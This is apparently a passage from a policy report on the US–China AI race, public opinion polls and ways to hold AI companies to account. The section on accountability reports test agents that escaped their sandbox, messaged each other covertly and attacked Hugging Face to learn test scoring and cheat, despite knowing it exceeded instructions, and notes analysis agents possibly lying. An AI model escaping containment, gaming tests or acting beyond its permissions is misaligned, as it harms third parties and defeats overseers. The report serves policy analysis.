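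Others would rely on a commanding American lead. Aschenbrenner wanted one partly to leave time for alignment, but also so that the United States could negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that America would first have to reach superintelligence without China attacking, and then either pressure China into accepting the rules or disarm it without unacceptable consequences. An American monopoly could also help a dictator take power in the United States.

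Supporters of an American lead can reply that China is less likely to gamble if it has no realistic chance of winning, and Stafford and colleagues' model supports this. The lead would probably have to be much larger than it is now to have that effect, and America would have to protect it from spies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where level five means withstanding a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They expect companies to need more than a few months to reach level four or five.

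A leading country can reduce the risk of an accident by its rival without giving up its lead. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have hurt Americans too. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing solutions to alignment for the same reason. But some alignment methods also make a model more useful, whereas a nuclear lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. A government would therefore have to decide which methods reduce the risk of an accident enough to justify helping its rival catch up.

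## What does the public want, and whom does it trust?

Most Americans want the United States to lead in AI, and most also think the technology is developing too fast. Supporters and critics of the race framing can therefore each cite a poll that seems to support them. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the pollsters asked about different things.

### How much Americans want to lead

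In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 Americans how important it was for their country to be the world leader in developing and using AI. On a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest), 37% chose 10 and 72% chose 6 or higher. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) treats this as "a resounding yes" to whether the public shares the White House's view of AI as a contest America must win. That overstates the result, because someone who chooses 6 thinks leadership matters but may not want to sacrifice much for it, and RAND did not ask what people would sacrifice.

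US leadership in AI appeared to matter less to the public a year later. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. Part of the difference from RAND's 72% comes from the cutoff each organisation used. RAND's figure would have been about 56% if it had counted only scores of 8 or higher.

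In Pew's survey, 56% of people aged 65 and over said leadership was extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. The share was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats.

More Americans also thought China was ahead in AI (36%) than thought the United States was (12%), and a third weren't sure. Most tests of the best models put the United States ahead, but few Americans think it has the lead that politicians warn of losing.

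RAND found that people who considered themselves more familiar with AI rated American leadership as more important, but were no more worried about China leading. It concluded that many Americans value leadership because they want AI's benefits. If so, some people who tell pollsters that America should lead are not thinking of a contest with China.

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, about two weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. The share who said too fast was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

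The same people also rated the importance of several goals for the government. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten considered it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control. About half gave promoting innovation the same rating, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with China. This comparison is fairer than comparing RAND's figure with another source's, because the same people rated every goal on the same scale. However, they could rate all the goals highly without having to choose between them.

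*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes a March poll in which support for AI guardrails and copyright protection was similarly more widespread than the belief that America must lead China in technology. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations, commissioned the poll. Many of the musicians, actors and writers the coalition represents fear that AI will replace them, and they would benefit from stronger copyright rules, so the poll deserves less weight than AP-NORC's.

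### When voters have to choose

Between 3 and 7 April 2026, the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter AI rules and protecting America's lead over China. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority chose stricter rules, even if this could mean giving up the lead. Republicans were less keen on regulation than Democrats, but more Republicans supported it than opposed it, even with the warning about China.

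In an earlier Change Research survey of 2,299 voters, from March 2025, a majority wanted to keep America's lead in AI and slow China down. A majority also preferred stricter rules at home, even if those rules made American companies less competitive.

Suppose a voter would rate the importance of American leadership 8 out of 10 and safety 9. RAND would count this voter among the 72% who think leadership is important, and Change Research would count them in the majority for stricter rules. Both would be right, because someone can rate two goals highly in one poll and still favor one of them when another poll makes them choose.

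Forced-choice questions also have a weakness, because the pollster decides what voters would give up with each option. Voters who accept that strict rules could *potentially* lose America its lead might answer differently if the loss were certain, or if they expected the winner to dominate everyone else. They might also be able to have both strict rules and the lead, since many safety rules take developers little time to follow.

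The wording of the options can shift the result considerably. In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for "a more cautious path" in AI, polled 1,040 Americans. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful approach over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the institute had described the careful approach as one that kept dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which few people would oppose. The institute also asked whether America should use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, or build one as fast as possible to outpace China. Respondents still favored the cautious option, but by 50% to 23%.

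### Choosing between packages of rules

Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg avoided asking people to name a priority at all. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026), they ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. The survey company Dynata recruited 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each about the workplace, policing and warfare. Every proposal had three features:

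- Its aim was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI".
- Either government authorities or technology firms would write the rules.
- The rules would apply at either the national or the international level.

One person might have to choose between safety rules written by technology firms for a single country and innovation rules written by governments for the whole world. Any of these three features could explain that person's choice. But for any one feature, the other two balance out over many thousands of choices, so researchers can calculate how much each feature changes a proposal's chance of being chosen.

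Safety made the biggest difference. It raised a proposal's chance by 12 percentage points, from about 44% to 56%. Government authority and international rules each added only about a quarter as much. The results also varied by country:

| Country | Aim | Who writes the rules | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | No clear preference | Government | National |
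| Germany | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |

Chinese respondents leaned towards safety, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. When Lundgren and Tallberg left out the weights that correct for unrepresentative samples, the preference became statistically significant. Only 61% of participants passed a demanding test of whether they were reading carefully, but the results were slightly stronger among those who passed.

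The least popular package overall combined innovation, rules written by firms and national regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg consider this the closest to current American policy. They also found that the preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker among people with a high income, a high level of education and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these. Most senior officials and technology executives have all three, which could help explain why they misjudge what other people want. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

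This experiment is better evidence that people put safety first than any of the polls, because respondents did not have to state a principle and the order of the options could not produce the result. It is weaker evidence about the race, because none of the proposals mentioned China or a national lead, and people may value beating a rival more than they value "technological innovation". People in the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, showed no clear preference for international rules, which suggests that a country's position does affect what its people want.

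### Can messages about the race change minds?

The best-known experiment on race messages is now history. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a larger survey of American attitudes to AI. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people then read one of three short news articles:

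- A senior official on the National Security Council argued that America should invest heavily to stay ahead.
- Elon Musk warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war.
- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and called for AI to benefit all of humanity.

Participants then rated their agreement with two policies: investing more in military AI even if this made the arms race worse, and cooperating with China even if this meant giving up some American advantages. On average, they weakly agreed with both. Their answers to the two were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.05), so people who wanted cooperation were hardly less likely to want military investment.

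Only Musk's warning made much difference, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. The official's call to stay ahead did not noticeably increase support for it. Everyone in the experiment, including the comparison group, had already read that an arms race was beginning, so Zhang and Dafoe could measure the effect of an extra argument but not the effect of the race idea itself. Their results therefore don't show that race rhetoric fails to influence the public. The experiment also took place before ChatGPT, when far fewer people had used AI or had any opinion about it.

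*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compares how important the American public and machine learning researchers thought it was for companies and governments to carefully manage the risks of US–China competition over AI. The public's average rating was 2.52 out of 3, and the researchers' was 1.77. A politician could quote the public's score as proof that voters care about the race, but the question was about making it less dangerous, and people can want that without wanting to win.

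In more recent experiments, reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), people who read about campaigns using AI to deceive voters became more likely to put safety ahead of innovation and to support stopping AI development altogether. Even among people who had not read about deception, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats supported a ban. Lundgren and Tallberg likewise found the strongest preference for safety among people who thought AI was risky and unpredictable. Public support for caution could therefore grow after a serious accident, or shrink if AI mostly proves useful.

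### Little trust in companies or politicians

Americans want rules for AI, but they don't think highly of the people who would write or follow them. Will Johnson (2026) writes in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* that most voters do not trust AI company leaders to make decisions in society's best interests. In AP-NORC's September poll, 31% of adults approved of how Trump was handling AI. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23% chose the Democrats, 21% the Republicans, and 39% said neither could be trusted to do a good job.

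People can want a government to regulate AI even if they have little confidence in it. Lundgren and Tallberg found that trust in government did not predict whether someone thought AI needed regulation. Even people with high trust in technology companies slightly preferred rules written by governments. Someone who distrusts both may still prefer government rules because voters can remove a government.

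Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, a 2025 survey of 25 countries, found that people had more trust in their own governments and the EU to regulate AI than in the United States or China. According to Stanford HAI, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reported that 48% had little or no trust in the United States.

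Pew's next survey covered more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026. People in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka trusted China more than the United States or the EU to regulate AI, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN presented the results as a contest in *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026), although its claim covered only 12 countries and regions. The two Pew surveys included different countries, so the new results don't prove that trust in China rose.

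People also don't necessarily trust whoever they think is winning. The consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries for a 2026 report. In 11 of those countries, a clear majority thought China was ahead of the United States in AI, but that did not make China the more trusted country, as The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* explains.

Confidence in international bodies is harder to judge. The EU's 53% is encouraging for supporters of common rules, but the EU has courts and the power to impose fines, which a new global AI agency might lack. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, support for international rules was strongest for military AI. People with more confidence in the United Nations were only slightly more supportive of international rules than everyone else.

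### China and the United States

The widest gap in trust is between Chinese and American attitudes to AI itself. Edelman (2025), a public relations company that runs a yearly survey of trust, questioned about 1,000 people online in each of five countries in October 2025. Its results make China look like a different world:

| | Brazil | China | Germany | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust AI | 67% | 87% | 39% | 36% | 32% |
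| Embrace its growing use | 35% | 54% | 16% | 18% | 17% |
| Reject its growing use | 24% | 10% | 42% | 46% | 49% |
| Use AI at work at least weekly (employees) | 61% | 60% | 38% | 37% | 37% |
| Trust CEOs to tell the truth about generative AI | 54% | 83% | 33% | 32% | 27% |
| Trust government leaders to do so | 38% | No data | 29% | 28% | 24% |

Much of the gap reflects general trust in institutions rather than views about AI. Edelman (2026) also publishes an index of average trust in business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations, on which China scores 80 and the United States 47. People who trust most institutions will probably trust a new technology that those institutions promote.

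Chinese respondents may also use survey scales differently. Lundgren and Tallberg found that these respondents rated every proposal higher, even opposing ones, and thought this probably reflected a style of answering more than a real difference in preferences. People in an authoritarian country may also be reluctant to criticise the authorities to a stranger. Edelman did not ask Chinese respondents about government leaders, the question where that reluctance would matter most.

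### Does trust speed adoption?

The Stimson Center's essay argues that public trust is the way to win the AI race, because people who think a technology is dangerous will resist using it. It suggests that China may be ahead in a way that rankings of the best models don't capture, since Chinese people trust AI more. It attributes this trust partly to experience, as digital payments, transport and healthcare improved quickly in China while incomes rose. Many people in the West instead associate technology with stagnant wages and insecure work. The essay recommends earning trust through independent safety evaluations, open government and protection for workers.

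Edelman's figures provide some support. Among Americans who trust AI, 43% embrace its growing use and 14% reject it, compared with 3% and 74% of those who distrust it. Of the Americans who use AI less than once a month, 70% give distrust of the technology or worries about their data as a reason. Edelman also estimated that trusting AI makes someone about 16% more likely to be an enthusiastic adopter, roughly the same effect as being well informed about it. The company's head, Richard Edelman (2025), called public unease the "soft underbelly" of the AI boom. The company has an interest in concluding that trust increases adoption, because it advises businesses on how to win trust.

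Enthusiasm differs from use, however, and trust can follow use as well as lead to it. Someone might start using AI because a colleague recommended it and come to trust it later. In Brazil, Germany, Britain and the United States, trust in AI was 36 to 45 points higher among people who said it had greatly improved their understanding of complex ideas than among those who said it had made no real difference.

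The table gives a rough test of the claim. Workers in Brazil and China, where people trust AI more, use it more often than workers in the other three countries. But trust is 20 points higher in China than in Brazil, and workers in China use AI no more often. Five countries are too few to settle whether the claim is true, especially as they differ in age, income and type of work.

People also use products from sources they say they distrust. In RAND's survey, 38% of Americans rated their concern about China leading the world in AI at the top of the scale. Yet a few months earlier, DeepSeek's app had become the most downloaded in both Apple's and Google's American stores. RAND also points out that a third of American adults use TikTok, despite repeated calls to ban it on security grounds.

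The Stimson Center's essay contains other explanations for slow adoption in the West. Western companies mostly use AI in office work, which is harder to automate than manufacturing, and one report found that 95% of American AI projects had no measurable effect on profits. A company that earns nothing from AI has little reason to use more of it, even if its staff trust the technology. The essay cites robots and automated ports as evidence of China's lead, but these depend on decisions by managers and officials and hardly at all on public trust.

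Trust probably matters most where people can refuse. A patient can turn down an AI diagnosis, and voters can block a data centre, but an office worker may have to use whatever AI their employer buys. In Britain and the United States, at least two-thirds of those who distrust AI feel that generative AI is being forced on them. Companies can evidently spread a technology without winning people over, although people who resent it may oppose the next project.

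The essay also assumes that safety measures will increase trust, which none of these surveys tested. Safety testing and disclosure might reassure people, but they might also alarm them by revealing dangers they had not heard of. A study could test the assumption by measuring how much people use an AI service before and after an independent audit, and comparing the change with that in a similar group who never heard about the audit.

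### Trust without oversight

Edelman's results show public approval, which doesn't prove that AI is trustworthy or that a government regulates it well. Some of the approval also looks odd, since 85% of Chinese respondents who trust AI agreed that generative AI was being forced on them whether they wanted it or not. Perhaps many of them tend to agree with survey statements. Or they may like the technology while feeling they have no say in it, in which case their trust is weak evidence of whether anyone has to answer to them.

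People with high trust in AI can still want rules for it. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, Chinese respondents rated the need for AI regulation at an average of 5.59 on a seven-point scale, the highest of the seven countries and just above the American average of 5.40. In a Jamestown Foundation survey of elite Chinese students, 80% expected AI to do more good than harm, but 31% thought the government should regulate it and only 6% thought it should not.

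Americans' trust can be just as poor a guide to oversight. In Pew's 2025 survey, 54% of Republicans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats, IT-Online reported. Both groups live under the same laws and regulators. They differ mainly in what they think of the president, so the figures could reverse after an election even if the rules stayed the same.

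## How could AI companies be held to account?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to do it. The incident is a useful test of ways to hold AI companies to account because OpenAI, outside investigators and a state attorney general have all published accounts of it.

### What happened at Hugging Face

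OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks switched off, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models should have stayed in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no open route to the internet, but they got out and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible.

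METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, investigated how the agents behaved. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately but found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat. Many had tasks that the test's designers had accidentally made impossible. The agents recognised that attacking another company was outside their instructions, but most joined in anyway.

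The known damage was small. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Nobody was hurt, which mattered legally because some of the new AI rules apply only after someone dies or is injured.

State officials reacted quickly. In early August, fifteen states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama announced a subpoena three weeks later, and California sued in November.

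### Safety plans and incident reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework that sets out which AI abilities they consider dangerous and how they guard against them. Developers must also publish a report with each new model. About every three months, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risks from models they use internally, according to a California Legislature analysis. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* adds that they may not lie about these risks or about whether they follow their own frameworks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

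*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that under the law, the state trusts developers to design their own precautions because they know most about their models, but makes them disclose evidence that officials can check. Legislators can use that evidence to write better laws later. Without it, they would have to choose between acting before anyone knows what works and waiting until people get hurt.

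In July, however, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the Hugging Face break-in. According to KQED, the law requires developers to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Even when developers must report an incident, they have 15 days to tell the state and do not have to tell the public. People learned about the break-in because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose it.

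Legislators created part of this gap with late amendments. Another California Legislature analysis lists changes that made some types of incident reportable only if they cause actual harm, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and made the assessments of internal models confidential. Legislators had already dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to the California Assembly. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told KQED after the break-in that he still considered the law strong. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that by September he was calling its failure to cover the hack a mistake.

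AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes similar laws in New York and Illinois. The EU has gone further, at least on paper:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | The state | The European Commission's AI Office |
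| Deadline for most reports | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

A 3% penalty for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion would be $600 million, 600 times the most California can seek for a single violation.

The EU's duties apply to developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. All of these developers must document how they built their models. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, adds detail to these duties and gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

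OpenAI might still have had an argument for not reporting the break-in to the EU. The Act covers models that companies put on the European market. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI said it had never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

The objection that such laws produce paperwork instead of safety is common, but it applies more to safety frameworks than to incident reports. A report of an actual escape gives officials something to investigate. Developers who write their own frameworks can make promises that are easy to keep, and an inspector may find a company in full compliance with a weak plan. KQED cites the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development when their models approach certain dangers.

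But a company can report only what it notices. California's suit alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's resources. A broader duty to report would have helped only if OpenAI had been watching more carefully, so legislators would need to set standards for monitoring too.

California is considering proposals to widen incident reporting and let the state set minimum safety standards, instead of leaving the standards to each company. The proposals appear in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They result from Governor Gavin Newsom's September order for agencies to work on new safety rules, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop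 new AI safety plans* (2026). On 7 December legislators introduced AB 1, which builds on SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, expects AB 1 to pass in some form.

### What an auditor needs

SB 53 doesn't require third-party audits. Governor Newsom has since signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. His recommendations still include requiring developers to submit to independent checks.

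METR's work at OpenAI was an investigation after an accident, not a regular audit, but it shows what an auditor needs, starting with access. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices instead of the two they had planned. On the first visits they worked with about 285 records of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI supplied almost 1,200 records chosen by a simpler and broader search. METR says the extra visits greatly improved its understanding, so an auditor limited to two days, with no right to ask for more, would have written a worse report.

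The investigators also talked to nine OpenAI researchers but could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, or retrieve data directly from OpenAI's systems.

Nobody could have read all this material in six days, so the investigators had AI agents do much of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR could not rule out that the agents doing the analysis had lied. Future auditors could compare the results with those from another developer's model, but they would have to either give a competitor's product access to OpenAI's confidential records or run that model on OpenAI's own machines.

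The second requirement is independence. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, which METR valued at about $400,000. METR also depends on good relations with AI companies, and its researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

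Financial auditing has had worse conflicts of interest. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal the next year, and Congress then barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. For AI, a regulator could choose the auditor and charge developers for the audit. A legal right of access would also help, because auditors who don't need a developer's invitation can criticize it with less risk of being shut out.

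The small number of experts would be harder to deal with. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor now works for the California office that receives incident reports. Nothing suggests that any of them acted improperly. But an auditor who may later want a job at a frontier developer has a reason to be lenient with it. A waiting period before such moves would reduce that incentive.

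The third requirement is the power to publish. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, or how training had produced it. A regulator would most want answers on those three points. OpenAI could also remove almost any non-public information from the report, and it allowed METR to quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning.

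Companies have secrets worth protecting, including details of how they train their models. METR addressed this by stating on the first page of its report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted. Readers can then tell whether secrecy has weakened the findings, even if they can't see what is missing. A law could go further and let a regulator settle disputes over what to remove.

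METR could question OpenAI and publish a judgement but had no power to punish the company, which may be why OpenAI gave it more than a thousand unredacted records. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is true, OpenAI was far more open with METR than with the state, which could sue it.

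Aviation offers a partial model for holding AI companies to account. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, can compel companies to provide evidence and publishes its findings. It does not fine anyone, and lawyers can't use its conclusions about the cause of a crash in a suit for damages. METR has proposed a similar practice for AI, so far only a voluntary one, according to The Decoder. Companies would log incidents of misbehaviour by their agents, and independent researchers would investigate the worst ones or at least review the company's investigation.

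### Agreeing with Anthropic, but not with its evidence

Auditors can also examine a company before anything goes wrong. Anthropic published a risk report concluding that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) was low. METR assessed this claim in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

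METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because it thought the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

This verdict is neither a pass nor a fail, but it contains a useful warning. If the main protection is that models can't do much harm, that protection weakens with each new model. The verdict can also go out of date quickly. METR's October report covered the situation in July, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

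The review is good evidence that an audit can do more than confirm that safeguards exist. METR examined whether the evidence justified the conclusion, whereas a checklist might have covered only whether Anthropic had a risk report and a monitoring system, and it had both. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An auditor with access only to published documents would have rated the monitoring too highly.

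METR was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk, so even a thorough and honest audit may miss a dangerous model. Misalignment testing is too new for an auditor's approval to provide the assurance it does in accounting. Anthropic also had no legal duty to act on the criticism. A regulator could strengthen such a review by setting a deadline for the company to fix the weaknesses or explain why it won't.

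Mandatory audits could favour large companies, which can more easily pay for them. The $400,000 in computing that METR used in six days would be a trivial expense for OpenAI but a serious one for a start-up. Exempting smaller developers solves most of this problem, but a small developer can still build a dangerous model, especially as training gets cheaper. Legislators could fund audits for small developers whose models score highly on tests of dangerous abilities.

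### Protecting people who speak up

Employees can see things that a visiting auditor would miss. Someone at OpenAI might have noticed agents leaving the sandbox in June and warned the state before the agents reached Hugging Face. To do so, the employee would need somewhere to report the problem and some confidence that they would keep their job.

SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report dangers, and lets those employees sue over retaliation. But late amendments removed contractors from the protection, and the San Francisco Public Press reports that the final definition of a covered employee excludes most people who work for AI companies. According to the same article, the law protects reports of only four kinds of incident. In three of these, someone must already have died or been injured, and the fourth involves predicting a catastrophe. An engineer worried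 about agents getting onto the internet could not have been sure of protection.

California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. It doesn't cover many of the most important warnings about AI, because a badly built sandbox, for example, may be dangerous without being illegal. The EU's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but they too protect only employees who report a breach.

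Employees who speak out have reason to fear retaliation. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let it cancel the shares of former employees who criticised it. Altman said the company had never done this, and OpenAI dropped the clause after the news site Vox revealed it. Since then, some employees have spoken openly. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI staff who warned of a "meaningful risk" that rapid progress could soon lead to a catastrophic loss of control.

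Companies reasonably worry that employees will reveal trade secrets or misunderstand what they have seen. A law can reduce both problems by protecting confidential reports to a regulator, which can check them before anything becomes public. Protecting any honest report of a serious danger, whether or not the danger involves breaking the law, would have been much more useful in July than SB 53's list.

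### Making the company pay

Under ordinary liability law, a company that carelessly harms someone has to compensate them. The victim can sue, and their lawyers can then demand internal documents and question staff under oath. This law already applies to AI companies in every American state.

Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for the cost of investigating the attack and repairing its systems. It would have to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, so the case would depend largely on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. California says the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI could point out that isolated test environments are standard practice and that other developers' models have escaped too.

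Criminal law fits the case less well. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing on purpose, it would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That law mostly punishes people who break into computers intentionally, and no one at OpenAI seems to have intended this attack.

Liability compensates for some harm, and the prospect of paying gives companies a reason to be careful. It works badly for disasters so large that no company could pay for them. Suppose each break-in like this one causes $5 million of damage and also carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The disaster adds an expected cost of $100 million to each break-in. A developer that compensates its victims for the ordinary damage pays $5 million, less than 5% of the expected total of $105 million. If the disaster happens, the developer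 goes bankrupt and most victims get nothing.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages in the smaller cases to reflect the disaster that might have happened. In this example the developer would pay an extra $100 million. This would give it the right incentive, but only if the court knew the odds of a disaster. Nobody can say whether they were 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million, and at 1 in 10 million the extra payment would fall to $100,000.

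Weil would also require developers to carry insurance. An insurer that might have to pay for a break-in has reason to inspect the sandbox first and charge careless developers more. But insurers set prices using past claims, and AI has produced few. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that several insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. None of the three laws in the table above requires insurance.

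Nuclear power offers a precedent. American law makes each plant's operator buy about $500 million of insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. In return, the law caps what the industry has to pay. A similar arrangement for AI would ensure that victims of an accident got some money, but a low cap would give companies less reason to be careful.

From 9 December 2026, EU countries are due to apply a new, stricter product liability law that covers software. People will be able to claim for injuries, damaged property and lost data without proving that the manufacturer was careless. The law compensates individuals, not businesses, so it would not have helped Hugging Face.

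### Approval before release

Under licensing, a developer needs a regulator's approval before it acts. Medicines and passenger aircraft are regulated this way. No American law requires a licence to release a frontier model, and the EU's duties on developers don't include advance approval either.

The most detailed proposal from a company's leader is Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026. He explains that Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws, such as SB 53, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and detailed rules might have created useless work while missing the main risks. He now thinks the risks are clear enough for binding rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. His proposal has five parts:

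- A qualified third party must test every model above a certain level of computing power for risks in four areas, which are cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.
- The government can block or deter the release of a model that poses unacceptable risks in those areas.
- The testers can come from a government agency or from private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.
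- Developers must protect their models from theft and regularly test their own security.
- Developers must promptly report safety incidents in the four areas.

This goes well beyond SB 53 and would impose real costs on Anthropic. Amodei also addresses the danger that officials could use the power to punish a company they dislike. The law would let them block a model only because of the four risks, and it would include protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

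The proposal's main weakness is that it fits the Hugging Face incident poorly. Most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had no plans to release, so a regulator with power over releases would have had nothing to block. Amodei's reporting rule would have covered the incident, but only after OpenAI found out about it. His security rules mostly aim to prevent theft, but OpenAI needed to contain its own agents. None of the proposal's five parts provides compensation for companies such as Hugging Face. Amodei's later proposal to place outside evaluators inside each company comes closer to addressing such incidents, because the evaluators could see what happens before release.

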